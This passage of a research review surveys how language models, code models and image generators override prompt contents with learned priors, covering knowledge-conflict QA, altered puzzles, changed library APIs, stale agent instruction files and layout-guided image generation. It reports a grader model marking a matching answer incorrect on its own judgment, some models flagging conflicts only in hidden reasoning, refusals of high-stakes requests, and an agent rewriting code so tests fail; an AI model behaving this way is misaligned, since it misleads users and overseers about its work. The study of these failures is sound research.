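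Each question came with several kinds of passage. One agreed with the model. Another made a plausible case for the rival answer, and a longer version of it also explained why the rival answer was correct. The last made an implausible claim, such as dating the US Navy's first use of a nineteenth-century torpedo to 1752. The models then met these passages in five tasks:

- copying out the sentence that answers the question
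- answering only from the passage
- answering only from the model's own knowledge, with the passage as a distraction
- combining the passage with the model's knowledge and reporting both answers
- reading two conflicting passages and reporting both answers.

The study tested five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, plus GPT-5.2. Conflict had little effect on copying, and some models even copied better from implausible passages. It had a large effect on tasks that required knowledge. The table shows accuracy for three of the open models.

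| Model and task | Passage agrees | Plausible contradiction | The same with an explanation | Implausible contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, passage only | 65.3% | 28.5% | 42.2% | 38.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, passage only | 78.8% | 47.2% | 57.4% | 42.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, passage only | 87.4% | 70.2% | 85.5% | 41.6% |
| Mistral-7B, own knowledge only | 62.6% | 18.4% | 6.4% | 51.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, own knowledge only | 82.8% | 48.5% | 28.1% | 62.5% |
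| Qwen2.5-14B, own knowledge only | 76.7% | 25.7% | 4.1% | 48.4% |

Accuracy in the passage-only rows falls when the passage contradicts the model's prior, as expected if the prior interferes. In the other rows, the passage interferes with the prior. GPT-5.2 behaved the same way. When told to ignore the passage, it scored 89.2% with an agreeing passage, 33.7% with a plausible contradiction and 71.8% with an implausible one.

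Explanations make a passage more persuasive, which helps models when they have to report what it says and hurts them when they have to ignore it. The explanations are part of the passage; the researchers did not ask the models to reason aloud. In one example, a plausible passage states that many people in the fishing village of Kodimunai work in IT, medicine and similar fields, and the longer version attributes the change to better education and nearby cities. When the passage included an explanation, four of the five open models improved on the passage-only task, and all five got worse at answering from their own knowledge.

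The paper also reports results for only the questions that a model answered perfectly from an agreeing passage. These figures look like running averages across the four kinds of passage, because sequences such as 100, 50, 33.3 and 25 keep recurring. As reported, the passage-only scores are lower with an explanation than without, which seems to contradict the main results. Undoing the averaging gives Mistral-7B 25.6% without the explanation and 46.0% with it, in line with the main results.

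Length or repetition might also account for part of the effect. Sun and colleagues tested this by repeating the plausible passage until it was about as long as the version with an explanation. Repetition helped on the passage-only task at least as much as the explanations did, and it distracted the models less than the explanations did when they had to use their own knowledge. When a task called for both answers, the remaining errors tended to favour whichever answer appeared more often in the prompt. Repeating a passage adds no new evidence, so the repetition's influence is useful only if the model should have followed the passage anyway. A second passage can be a good reason to change an answer if it comes from an independent source, as in the tests by Xie and colleagues.

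The models did worst on tasks that called for both answers. When given a plausible contradiction and told to combine it with what they knew, the open models listed exactly the two expected answers in at most 2.1% of cases. They usually gave only one of the two.

These results are hard to reconcile with the near-perfect compliance that Jeripity Venkata found. GPT-5.2 lost about 31 points on the passage-only task when the passage was implausible, while the slightly newer GPT-5.5 lost none on a similar instruction. Differences in the test materials probably explain much of the gap. Sun and colleagues used longer passages and four answer options, and their passage-only task often required some inference, whereas Jeripity Venkata's models could copy a name from a single sentence. Some errors on the harder task may therefore come from misreading the passage. OLMo2-13B scored only 25.9% on it even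 when the passage agreed with its priors, which suggests that the format caused more difficulty than the conflict did.

### Altered puzzles and reasoning models

Altered puzzles are a cleaner test of override than documents with false claims, because a puzzle's conditions are true by definition.

*Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark of this kind called ReasoningTrap. One item adapts the rabbit puzzle behind the Fibonacci sequence. In the classic version, each pair of rabbits takes a month to mature and then produces a new pair every month, so the number of pairs runs 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8. The altered version makes the starting pair permanently infertile, so the population never grows. A model answering without extended reasoning got this right. A reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of thought before answering, dismissed the literal reading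 as trivial, treated the infertility as temporary, and went back to the Fibonacci sequence.

The benchmark's 164 problems consist of 80 puzzles built on ten classic ideas and 84 competition mathematics problems with a changed condition. To make the mathematics problems, Jang and colleagues had GPT-4o mini propose five alterations to each of 220 originals. They used o4-mini to discard any that were contradictory or unsolvable, or that left the answer unchanged, and a person with mathematical training checked the rest, which left 84 of the 1,100 proposals.

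They compared models with and without extended reasoning. For DeepSeek, they compared V3 with R1, a version trained to reason. The other models can run either way. The mathematics columns below cover the 34 problems from the AIME, an American high-school competition.

| Model | Altered AIME, no reasoning | With reasoning | Altered puzzles, no reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 43.4% | 29.6% | 67.7% | 37.2% |
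| Qwen3-235B | 42.7% | 20.8% | 64.5% | 38.0% |
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | 45.6% | 39.7% | 54.0% | 50.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.2% | 46.1% | 65.9% | 65.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 50.7% | 46.7% | 73.3% | 52.8% |

Reasoning lowered accuracy in every pair, but some of the drops were too small to be convincing. The margins of error on the AIME problems are about seven points, so only the two Qwen models show a clear drop there. On the puzzles, Claude 3.7 Sonnet also lost about 20 points, but Gemini 2.5 Flash was unaffected, so extended reasoning evidently doesn't necessarily make a model rigid.

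When reasoning through the puzzles, Qwen3-32B usually registered the changed condition but then departed from it, so misunderstanding cannot explain the results. Jang and colleagues had another model judge whether the early part of each response took the stated conditions into account. Qwen's responses passed this check 96.3% of the time with reasoning and 84.2% without it. Among the responses that passed, accuracy was 38.3% with reasoning and 74.3% without it.

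Cutting the reasoning short helps test whether models do worse on altered problems only because those problems are harder. With unlimited reasoning, Qwen3-32B solved 72.8% of the original AIME problems and 29.6% of the altered ones. When the researchers made it answer after 2,000 tokens, its accuracy fell to 28.7% on the originals but rose to 51.5% on the altered versions. If the altered problems were only harder, accuracy on them should not rise when the model has less time to think.

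Jang and colleagues sort the faulty reasoning into three types. In interpretation overload, the model keeps reinterpreting a plain condition until one reading restores the familiar problem. In input distrust, it treats part of the prompt as a typing or translation error by the user. For example, one altered puzzle included an explicit statement that it was not a Tower of Hanoi problem (a puzzle about moving discs between pegs), and the model treated the statement as a typo. In partial instruction attention, the model follows some of the conditions, typically the later or more prominent ones, and neglects the others.

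To measure how far the reasoning had drifted, they used a text-similarity score to check whether each paragraph of a response was closer to the solution of the original problem or of the altered one. Accuracy held up until roughly 40% of the paragraphs resembled the original solution, then fell sharply. Wrong responses from reasoning models increasingly resembled the original solution as they went on. The score is crude because the two solutions share much of their vocabulary, but the trend is what we would expect if the models gradually reverted to the familiar solution.

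Adding a note that the problem contained no typing errors and that the model should follow it as written helped somewhat. The best of three such notes raised Qwen3-32B's score on the altered AIME problems from 29.6% to 42.7% without lowering its score on the originals, which was still much higher.

All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages are a poor guide to current ones. The altered riddles in *The Riddle Riddle* are more recent evidence that remembering an original makes its altered version harder to solve. The cause of the rigidity is also unclear. The reasoning models had gone through reinforcement learning, which rewards correct final answers, but Jang and colleagues did not test which part of that training was responsible.

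### When the text should prevail

A little arithmetic shows when a model is right to reject a document that contradicts it. Suppose a model is 95% sure of its answer, which is odds of 19 to 1 against a particular rival. Suppose also that a document would name that rival 90% of the time if the rival were correct, but only 1% of the time if the model were correct. After reading a document that names the rival, the odds in favour of the model's answer should be

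19 × 0.01 / 0.90 ≈ 0.21

or a probability of about 17%. The model should change its mind. If it had been 99.9% sure, the same document would leave it about 92% sure, and it should keep its answer. The numbers are invented, but they show that a sensible reader would give way on obscure facts and hold firm on famous ones, much as the models tested by Jeripity Venkata did after stating their own answers.

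This calculation applies only when the question is about the world. Someone who asks who directed a film and includes a web page still wants the correct name. If the page is wrong, a model that repeats the error has failed that person, even though it was faithful to the context. The model should follow the page only if the page is more likely to be right than the model's own answer, as is often the case when the page describes something that changed after training.

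When the user stipulates facts, the model should answer from them whether or not they are true. This applies to puzzles, hypothetical questions, fiction and instructions to answer only from an attached document. It also applies to summarising, translating or extracting from a text, so a summary should not silently correct its source. Giving the remembered answer instead can count as an override in these cases.

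Models can also override conditions in the prompt when they grade answers. Developers often use one model to check whether another model's answer matches a reference answer. In an example from Sun and colleagues, the question was whether a toothache can be treated at home, and the reference answer was "Yes". The answer under review agreed, but it also repeated a passage's advice to put motor oil on the tooth. GPT-4o marked it incorrect because the advice was dangerous. The advice was dangerous, but the grade was supposed to record whether the answers matched, so a developer who relied on it would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other model. Over 50 graded answers, GPT-4o agreed with human graders less than the humans agreed with one another (0.79 against 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement).

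The best reply is often to do as asked and mention the contradiction, but forcing a choice between text and memory also leaves out this option. A model that suspects a typo in a puzzle can solve the puzzle as written and add a note. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (Luo, Rath and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models do this. The researchers took 86 exam-style questions in health, psychology and economics that five recent models could all answer reliably, and generated documents arguing for a wrong answer.

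A multiple-choice version also drew on two older collections of conflicts. Only about a third of responses mentioned the conflict. The models mostly adopted the document's answer, except in one of the older collections, whose claims were more obviously false. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 kept their own answers most often. Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro mentioned the conflict more often in their reasoning than in their explanations to the user. Many chat interfaces hide the reasoning by default, so users might never see those mentions.

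Luo and colleagues then placed the documents in realistic requests, such as updating a personal blog or drafting an official leaflet. When the stakes were high, Claude Sonnet 5 tended to refuse, whereas GPT-5.4 tended to do the work and correct the error. As the false documents became more plausible, the share of responses that flagged the conflict fell from nearly all to about a quarter. Part of this trend may be circular, because the plausibility ratings came from the same five models, and a model is bound to flag what it rates as implausible. The pattern is still worrying because users are least likely to catch subtle errors themselves. The models had no system prompt, the standing instructions that developers normally supply, and Luo and colleagues leave open how much a request to report contradictions would help.

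## Code that ignores a stated interface

Suppose a new release of an image library changes `resize(image, width, height)` to `resize(image, size)`, where `size` is the pair `(width, height)`. A developer pastes the new signature into a prompt and asks for a thumbnail 200 pixels wide and 100 high. The model writes `resize(image, 200, 100)`, using the old signature that still appears in most published code. The program stops with an error because the function no longer takes three arguments.

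The signature is part of the library's interface, or API, which consists of the functions a program can call, the arguments they take and the values they return. Interfaces are useful for studying overrides because running a program usually shows whether a call is valid. A library's own documentation is also more credible than a passage about a war with Taiwan, so a model has little reason to override it. Failures are hard to interpret, though, because programs fail for many reasons, most of them unrelated to learned priors.

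### Adopting an update and making it run

The NumPy example, in which GPT-4o mini called `np.unique` instead of the new function, comes from a set of 270 real updates to eight Python libraries. Ashik and colleagues took them from versions released after December 2023. Of the updates, 128 changed an existing function, 97 added a new one, and 45 removed or deprecated (advised against using, but did not yet remove) a function that had a recommended replacement. Eleven models with older training data had to write a short example for each update.

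The researchers measured the adoption rate, which is the share of outputs that made at least some use of the update, as judged by GPT-5 mini. They also measured the executable rate, which is the share of those outputs that ran without error in the right version of the library.

| What the prompt contained | Adoption rate | Executable rate |
|---|---|---|
| A short description of the update | 74.64% | 42.55% |
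| The description and full documentation | 92.87% | 66.36% |
| The same, with instructions to reason and check the code | about 95% | about 74% |

The first row provides little evidence about overrides. A model told only that a function exists has to guess its arguments, and it will often guess wrong with or without a conflicting learned prior. Failures in the other two rows are more informative because the documentation contained the information the model needed.

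The prompt in the last row told the model to reason first, then check its code against a short list and rewrite it if any check failed. The checks included whether a removed function still appeared and whether every argument existed. The executable rate rose by about 7.5 percentage points; the 11% improvement that Ashik and colleagues describe is relative. Most of the gain came from the self-check. It helped very little with deprecated functions, but the combined instructions raised the rate by about 10 points for modified functions and 11 for new ones.

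Modified functions were the hardest. Even with documentation, only 58.2% of the outputs that adopted a modification ran. Ashik and colleagues suggest that a small change to a familiar function conflicts most strongly with what the model has learned. That's plausible, but a small change is also easy to overlook. Deprecated functions were easier partly because the models had already learned many of the replacements.

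All of these models are old, and most are small. Ten were open models with 1 to 34 billion parameters. The eleventh, GPT-4o mini, did best, with an adoption rate of 98.6% and an executable rate of 76.6% when given documentation. The averages also hide some odd results. For modified functions, adding the documentation lowered CodeLlama-13B's executable rate from 41.9% to 14.3%, and the self-check then raised it to 64.2%.

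### Which failures are overrides?

Ashik and colleagues sorted the failures that remained under the best prompt. The table converts their percentages into approximate counts out of all 2,970 outputs.

| Outcome | Outputs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Ran without error | 1,994 | 67.1% |
| Ignored the update | 82 | 2.8% |
| Used only the old function | 32 | 1.1% |
| Mixed the old and new functions | 24 | 0.8% |
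| Invented or irrelevant code, and other failures to adopt | 57 | 1.9% |
| Adopted the update with wrong arguments | 208 | 7.0% |
| Adopted it but assumed the wrong behaviour | 125 | 4.2% |
| Adopted it but failed for another reason related to the update | 74 | 2.5% |
| Adopted it but failed for an unrelated reason | 374 | 12.6% |

Outright reversion to the old function accounts for about 1% of outputs. If learned priors also caused every omission, mixed output, wrong argument and wrong assumption about behaviour, the share would be about 16%. The true share is presumably in between, but the categories don't allow a closer estimate. GPT-5 mini classified the outputs and matched human labels in 45 of 50 checked cases.

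Wrong arguments are the largest group of errors that might include overrides, but some clearly aren't overrides. For instance, GPT-4o mini called SciPy's new `cubature` function correctly except that it misspelled the integration rule `genz-malik` as `genz-malek`. A wrong argument counts as an override only if it matches the old signature, and the researchers didn't record whether each one did.

*NovelAPIBench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) varied which facts about a function the prompt contained. The main experiment gave Qwen2.5-Coder-7B a set of 1,670 programs, each with a missing piece that called for a new or changed function. It included only tasks that the model had failed three times without help. Even with the function's name in the prompt, the model chose the wrong function in 41.9% of tasks, down from 83.1% without the name. The 41.9% includes programs that bypassed the function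 and did the job another way.

The comparison between new and changed functions is closer to a test of override. If a model has learned an old signature, stating the new one should help more with a changed function than with a function that wasn't in its training data. When the prompt already contained usage examples, adding the name and signature raised the pass rate from 61.2% to 71.4% for changed functions, but only from 68.5% to 69.1% for new ones. The gain was larger for changed functions in all six models tested, which had 7 to 32 billion parameters. Interference from the old signature would explain this, but so would usage examples that don't show the changed argument, which is closer to Liu and colleagues' explanation.

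A model has no old version of a company's private library to recall, but it can still apply patterns it learned from similar public libraries. *Learning from Execution* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used two recent public libraries as stand-ins for private ones and supplied exactly the documentation each task required. The table shows the share of tasks solved.

| Model | ndonnx, no documentation | With documentation | numba-cuda, no documentation | With documentation |
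|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 12.2% | 44.8% | 26.1% | 27.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.3% | 51.5% | 52.9% | 53.5% |
| GLM-4-Plus | 34.9% | 56.2% | 52.4% | 56.7% |

All the pass rates stayed below 60%. In one failed program for ndonnx, an array library, the model called `len(x)` on an array that doesn't support it and called `ndx.average`, which doesn't exist. NumPy arrays support `len`, and NumPy has an `average` function, so these look like prior-consistent errors. In another program, the model used a row's sum where it needed the mean, which is an ordinary logic mistake. Li and colleagues give these as examples but don't count how often each type occurred, so the pass rates can't be used to measure override.

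### Invented rules

Real updates affect only some functions, and models know those functions to different degrees. An invented rule can target whatever the model would otherwise write. Bae and colleagues used such rules with Llama 3 models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. They added a statement to each of a set of short Python exercises, telling the model either that a function or operator from its own earlier solution no longer existed, or that a function from that solution had been replaced by an identical one prefixed with `new_`. In the second case, a model that had used `sorted` only had to write `new_sorted`.

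| Share of responses that followed the statement | 1B | 3B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function removed | 5.1% | 15.6% | 17.4% |
| Function replaced by a renamed copy | 1.9% | 9.4% | 25.7% |
| Operator removed | 5.3% | 8.1% | 10.6% |

The models mostly did not follow the statements. Even when following them required only a new name, the 8B model used just the old function in 52.2% of responses and both the old and new functions in another 13.8%.

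Bae and colleagues also conclude that mentioning a replacement may do more harm than good, because compliant code was then less often correct. This holds for the 3B model, whose share of responses that both complied and worked fell from 11.1% to 4.1%, but not for the 8B model, whose share stayed at 14.1%. Mentioning the renamed function led the 8B model to attempt compliance more often, but the extra attempts failed.

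It is less clear how much of the non-compliance came from habit overriding the rule. Some prompts presented the rule as a fact about Python, which a model could reasonably treat as false. Others asked the model to imagine a language "like Python, except" for the rule, so there was no factual claim to reject. The published figures combine both kinds of prompt, so we can't tell from them how often models rejected the rule as false and how often they fell back on habit.

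Larger models followed the prompt more often in code but less often in question answering. When a prompt named a false capital city, the 1B model repeated it 47.7% of the time and the 8B model 0.5%. The researchers' overall conclusion, that larger models rely more on what they have learned, fits only the question-answering results. One possible reason is that following a rule in code takes skill. To solve an exercise without the usual function, a model has to find another way.

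Bae and colleagues also looked for signs of the conflict inside the models, using linear probes on the residual stream at the start of each response. Probes trained and tested on code reached at or near 100% accuracy in fairly early layers. This may not mean much, because the training data contrasted prompts containing a conflicting statement with ones containing a true statement, and a probe could succeed by recognising the type of sentence.

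A harder test was to train the probe on questions about capitals and Olympic champions, then apply it to code. In most layers, accuracy was close to 50%, no better than guessing. The best result was 80.65%, in layer 20 of 32 in the 8B model, but picking the best layer after seeing the results makes the probe look better than it is. In one layer of the 3B model, accuracy fell to 28.4%, so the pattern that indicated a conflict in questions tended to indicate the opposite in code. These results are weak evidence for a general internal signal of conflict.

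The researchers then tried activation steering, which adds a chosen direction to a model's internal values to change its output. When they steered towards the invented rules in code, between 6% and 24% of responses that had not followed the rule switched to following it. Steering with a direction derived from the question-answering probe switched 9.2% of the 8B model's responses in code. Steering back towards the model's own habits usually worked better. Even these modest rates may overstate how well steering works, because when a rule removed a function, any code without that function counted as following the rule, even if the code did not work.

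An older experiment avoided the problem of distrust by putting the rule into the program itself. Python lets a programmer swap the names of two built-in functions:

```python
len, print = print, len
```

If a Python program swaps the names `print` and `len`, `print("abc")` returns 3 and `len("abc")` displays the text. *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail* (2023) gave language models a swap of this kind, followed by the first line of a function and a description of what it should do. It then compared the probabilities the models assigned to a correct body, which respected the swap, and to one that used the names in the ordinary way. The models assigned higher probability to the ordinary version, and some became more confident in it as their size increased.

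The swap is a clean test in that the language's rules make the ordinary version wrong. But almost nobody writes such code, so the prior is about as strong as it could be. Like Memo Trap, the test compared two fixed options instead of letting the model write freely. It shows that early code models could ignore an unambiguous line of code, but it is a poor guide to how often current ones do.

### Stating only the version

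Tests of newer models mostly concern cases where the prompt gives the version of a library instead of its documentation. Developers often do this, for example by writing `numpy==1.26` at the top of a file. The model then has to remember what that version contained.

*LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 29 versions of PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy. In one task, the models filled in a missing function call in real code. Giving them a description of the function, with its name removed, raised accuracy by 10 to 20 points. Adding the version number did not raise it further.

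Missing knowledge explains this better than a failure to follow a constraint. Training data mix code from many versions, and a model that hasn't learned which function belongs to which version can't use the version number. When the models had to recite a function's signature for a stated version, roughly 6% to 14% of the parameters they gave belonged to a different version. When they chose the wrong function, they tended to pick a common one that exists in most versions. In these cases, the model relies on its prior without overriding any information in the prompt that it could have used.

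The gap is smaller in newer models, but it remains. Averaged over the tasks, GPT-5.5 scored 92.3% on functions that were unchanged across versions and 86.1% on functions that had changed. Cipollone and colleagues turned off extended reasoning in the main experiment. When they turned it on for three of the models in the PyTorch tasks, scores rose, but the gap still widened at the same rate in later versions.

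Outdated memory also causes errors when the prompt mentions no version. Majdoub, Hamid and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Library-Related Issues in LLM-Generated Code*, asked GPT-5.2 for a program using LangChain, a fast-changing library for building AI applications. Three of the program's import statements used outdated locations for LangChain components. The model had no documentation to follow, so these errors are not overrides. A system that fetched the documentation and then checked and corrected the code reduced GPT-5's library errors by 38.1%, though part of that reduction came from the checking.

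A program can also run in the stated version and still call deprecated functions, which that version's developers want to phase out. In *Environment-Aware Code Generation*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) therefore scored some tasks twice. The lenient score counts every program that passes its tests, while the strict score excludes those that call deprecated functions. The table shows how many of 82 tasks Llama-3.1-8B solved in each setting.

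| Task | Lenient | Strict |
|---|---|---|
| Writing new code | 25 | 18 |
| Writing new code, with retrieved documentation | 23 | 20 |
| Updating old code for a new version | 53 | 35 |
| Updating old code, with retrieved documentation | 55 | 36 |

About a quarter of the model's working new programs used a deprecated function, as did a third of its working updated programs. The new programs are better evidence of a prior, because the prompt for an update contains the old program, and the model may have copied from it. Retrieved documentation narrowed the gap for new code from seven tasks to three, a change too small to support a firm conclusion. Calling a deprecated function breaks the stricter rule against using one but not the version constraint, because the function still works in the stated version.

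None of these experiments measures how often a current frontier model writes the old call when given the documentation for a changed function. The rates in Ashik and colleagues' study probably overstate how often such models make this error, but these results don't show by how much.

### When the prompt is out of date

Coding tools often search a project for relevant code and add it to the prompt. If the search index is old, the prompt will contain an interface that no longer exists. In *When Retrieval Hurts Code Completion*, Weng, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this with 17 functions whose signatures had recently changed, taken from five Python projects. The prompts did not indicate which version of a function was current.

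| Outputs that used the old signature, out of 17 | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | GPT-4.1 mini |
|---|---|---|
| No retrieved code | 0 | 0 |
| Current version only | 0 | 0 |
| Old version only | 15 | 13 |
| Both versions | 4 | 5 |

The order of the two versions did not affect the totals in the last row. When only the old version was present, 28 outputs used an old signature, and 22 of those left out an argument that the current function requires.

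The models mostly had no correct memories for the prompt to override. Without any retrieved code, each model got only one function right, and its other 16 answers matched neither version. That function was `Session.get`, from the popular library requests. Qwen called it correctly from memory but used the old signature after seeing the old version, the only clear case of a correct memory being overridden. The prompt also told the models to use the retrieved code, so they were partly following instructions.

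Outdated instructions can mislead current coding agents too. *Codified Context* (2026) describes a software project in which an old specification of a combat system led an agent to route damage calculations through a deprecated path. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) measured the problem in 40 small Python projects. Each project's instruction file, which agents read before they start work, set conventions that contradicted the existing code. For example, the file might require `print` for status messages in a project that used logging throughout. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 5.5, and Codex CLI, running GPT-6 Sol, then had to add a feature to each project.

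The agents followed the instruction file in 90.1% of their choices and the existing code in 4.2%. For each pair of conventions, the file required one in some projects and the other in the rest, so the agents must often have followed it against their own preference. This is good evidence that current models can set aside a habit when told to, at least for coding conventions. However, Claude Code followed the file in fewer than half of its choices about how to store amounts of money and how to handle configuration.

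Claude Code mentioned the contradiction in 79 of 80 runs but still mostly followed the file. Codex CLI mentioned it in only two of 80. In 20 runs, Codex CLI changed existing code to fit the file's conventions, and 17 of those runs ended with the project's own tests failing.

Xu and Wu then added a sentence to the user's instructions, telling the agent to follow the existing code when it disagreed with the documentation and to report any inconsistencies. The share of choices that followed the code rose to 91.4%, the rewrites stopped, and every run passed its tests. They attribute the original behaviour to agents receiving the documentation as an instruction but the code as tool output. Developers train models to give tool output less authority so that text hidden in a web page can't take control of an agent.

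The experiment is consistent with this explanation but doesn't rule out others. A sentence saying which source takes precedence would probably change the agents' behavior whatever their original reason for following the file. A more direct test would put the same conventions in tool output and check whether the agents still followed them. The agents may also have been right to follow the file. Teams sometimes adopt a new convention before converting their old code, and in those projects the added sentence would make an agent keep writing in the style the team is trying to abandon.

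## Spatial instructions in image generation

An image generator that paints a car outside its specified box doesn't return an error message, as a wrong function call would. It still returns a finished picture, often a good one, so someone has to measure the car's position to find the error.

Besides a layout, users can supply a depth map or an edge map of the scene. A depth map is a greyscale image in which brightness shows how far each point is from the camera, and an edge map shows only outlines. Both maps fix almost every contour, while a box in a layout leaves an object's shape and pose open.

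### How boxes and maps enter the model

ControlNet, which Zhang, Rao and Agrawala introduced in 2023, adds a branch to a finished diffusion model. The original network stays frozen. The branch starts as a copy of the network's first half, receives the depth or edge map, and adds its output to the original network's internal values. For a single block F of the network, the output becomes

y = F(x; Θ) + Z₂(F(x + Z₁(c); Θ′))

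Here x is the block's usual input, c is the encoded map, Θ are the frozen weights and Θ′ the trainable copy. Z₁ and Z₂ are small layers whose weights start at zero, so at first the branch adds nothing and the model's output is unchanged. Training then increases the map's influence. The training loss is still the error in the predicted noise, and it does not compare the finished image with the map.

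A second approach turns each box into tokens. GLIGEN (2023) makes one grounding token from each box and its label, and adds new attention layers that feed these tokens into the image features. ReCo instead writes the coordinates into the prompt. *Spatial Chain-of-Thought* (Chen, Long and colleagues, 2026) does the same with a newer generator, putting each box directly after the phrase it belongs to. This placement makes clear which box goes with which object in a crowded scene, and the generator needs no extra layers.

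The third route suits recent generators that split the picture into patches and treat each patch as a token. An adapter draws the layout as a picture of coloured rectangles, splits it into condition tokens, and places them alongside the text and image tokens. All three groups then share one attention step. Each patch's attention weights add up to one, so more attention to the layout means less to the text or the rest of the picture.

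### Scoring with a detector

To check a picture against its layout, researchers run an object detector on it and compare the boxes it finds with the prescribed ones. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = area shared by the two boxes / total area they cover

Identical boxes score 1, and boxes that don't overlap score 0. A box of the right size that is shifted sideways by a third of its width scores only 0.5.

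Average precision (AP) extends this to many objects. It ranks detections by the detector's confidence and counts one as correct if it has the right label and overlaps a prescribed box enough. It then moves down the ranking, plotting precision (the share of detections so far that are correct) against recall (the share of prescribed boxes found so far), and takes the area under the curve. AP50 requires an IoU of at least 0.5, while plain AP averages over a range of stricter thresholds.

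### Familiar and unfamiliar layouts

The ReCo example at the start of this report comes from LayoutBench, which Cho and colleagues built to compare how models perform on familiar and unfamiliar layouts. They started three models from the same Stable Diffusion weights and trained each on 70,000 pictures from CLEVR, a collection of computer-rendered scenes of simple coloured solids. A CLEVR scene has three to ten evenly spread objects, which come in two sizes and have nearly square bounding boxes. Each test layout changed one of these properties, with 1,000 pictures per change.

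Two of the models, LDM and ReCo, draw all the objects at once. The third uses iterative inpainting, which draws one region at a time.

| Layout (AP50) | LDM | ReCo | Iterative inpainting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar (CLEVR) | 91.8 | 89.0 | 90.8 |
| At most 2 objects | 48.7 | 36.9 | 80.5 |
| 11 to 16 objects | 20.7 | 12.7 | 87.7 |
| Crowded in the centre | 28.0 | 17.4 | 83.8 |
| Along the edges | 15.1 | 8.7 | 82.1 |
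| Tiny objects | 0.0 | 0.0 | 7.9 |
| Large objects | 68.2 | 70.5 | 92.6 |
| Wide objects | 12.8 | 19.3 | 18.5 |
| Tall objects | 38.5 | 37.8 | 60.1 |
| Average of the unfamiliar layouts | 29.0 | 25.4 | 64.1 |

The detector isn't to blame for the low scores, since it reached 98.2 on correctly rendered pictures of the same unfamiliar layouts.

Some of the errors look prior-consistent, meaning that they lean towards what the models had seen in training. Given tiny boxes, LDM and ReCo tended to draw objects that were too big. Given wide boxes, the models often drew a small square object that left part of the box empty, and iterative inpainting sometimes filled the box with several objects in a row. Cho and colleagues describe these errors from looking at the pictures but don't count them.

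A lack of training examples is the obvious alternative explanation. A model that has never seen a wide object has learned to expect square ones, but it has also had no practice drawing anything else. Iterative inpainting helps separate these explanations because it was trained on the same pictures. It starts with a blank canvas, and at each step it receives the current picture, a mask marking one box, and a description of the object that belongs there. It paints that region and pastes the result into the picture, leaving everything outside the box unchanged. A last step fills in the background, so a layout of five objects takes six steps.

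The inpainting model was trained on no more objects near the edges than ReCo, yet it scored 82.1 on them against ReCo's 8.7. The training images must therefore have contained enough examples for a model to learn to draw objects there. Both models failed on wide and tiny objects, and a shortage of examples or resolution remains a good explanation for those failures.

Iterative inpainting pastes only what lies inside the box, so an object cannot spill over the border while the model is drawing it. Because this leaves the model little control over placement, the success along the edges does not mean that the method weakened the prior. Picture quality was also lower on familiar layouts, where the method's FID (a measure of how much a set of generated pictures differs from real ones; lower is better) was 12.7 against ReCo's 2.8.

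The fall in the table from about 90 to below 30 probably also overstates the effect of unusual arrangements. Cho and colleagues rendered further scenes that included familiar numbers and positions of objects, and they report that LDM and ReCo got steadily worse as the number of objects rose. If so, the models' scores for three to ten objects in the new scenes must be lower than their scores for two or fewer, and far below the 90 or so they reached on CLEVR. Cho and colleagues also found only a slight difference between scores for evenly scattered objects and for objects in the centre or along the edges. Something other than layout therefore seems to have hurt both models in the new scenes. One possible cause is the boxes, since the CLEVR boxes used in training contain small errors and the new ones are exact.

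Results for real objects support the same conclusion. Cho and colleagues built a second test with everyday objects, such as buses and suitcases, for models trained on photographs. Iterative inpainting led ReCo by only 39.1 to 38.9 AP on unusual positions and 31.4 to 30.9 on unusual numbers. Its lead was clear on pairs of objects in various spatial relations, where it scored 44.1 against 36.3 for GLIGEN and 18.7 for ReCo. ControlNet, which received the boxes as coloured areas, scored between 6.4 and 15.3 on the four parts of the test. Photographs vary much more than CLEVR scenes, and models trained on them seem to have less trouble with position itself.

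### Scores on later benchmarks

*7Bench* (Izzo, Parolari et al., 2025) tested four layout-guided models on 224 prompts with bounding boxes. Its layout score is the area under a curve showing the share of objects that pass each of a series of IoU thresholds, which roughly equals the average overlap. Scores ranged from about 0.05 to 0.5, depending on the model and the type of prompt. Boxes covering 3% to 10% of the image were the hardest, while overlapping boxes caused surprisingly little trouble.

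A larger successor allows a rough look at the prior. Parolari, Faccioli and Ballan (2026), in *Benchmarking Layout-Guided Diffusion Models through Unified Semantic-Spatial Evaluation*, generated about 319,000 images with six models. Half came from artificial prompts, with boxes placed mostly at random within a few rules. The other half came from captions of real photographs, with boxes matching the positions of objects in those photographs. The overall score is the harmonic mean of a text score and a layout score, so a model must do well on both to score highly.

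| Model | Artificial layouts | Layouts from photographs |
|---|---|---|
| MIGC | 0.708 | 0.755 |
| BoxDiff | 0.654 | 0.741 |
| GLIGEN | 0.614 | 0.752 |
| Attention Refocusing | 0.607 | 0.731 |
| Cross-Attention Guidance | 0.375 | 0.537 |
| Stable Diffusion, without the boxes | 0.252 | 0.451 |

Stable Diffusion, in the last row, never received the boxes, so any overlap came from its learned prior and from chance. It scored 0.451 on layouts from photographs and 0.252 on artificial ones, presumably because objects in photographs tend to be where the model would have placed them anyway. A test built from photographs therefore counts overlap that a model might have produced without using the boxes. All five layout-guided models also did better on the layouts from photographs, and MIGC, the best of them, gained the least. We would expect this if weaker layout control left more to the prior, but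 the prompts also differ between the two halves of the test, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Parolari and colleagues found that layout caused more errors than text, and that every model got worse as prompts named more objects. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence of what current generators can do.

### Moving only the boxes

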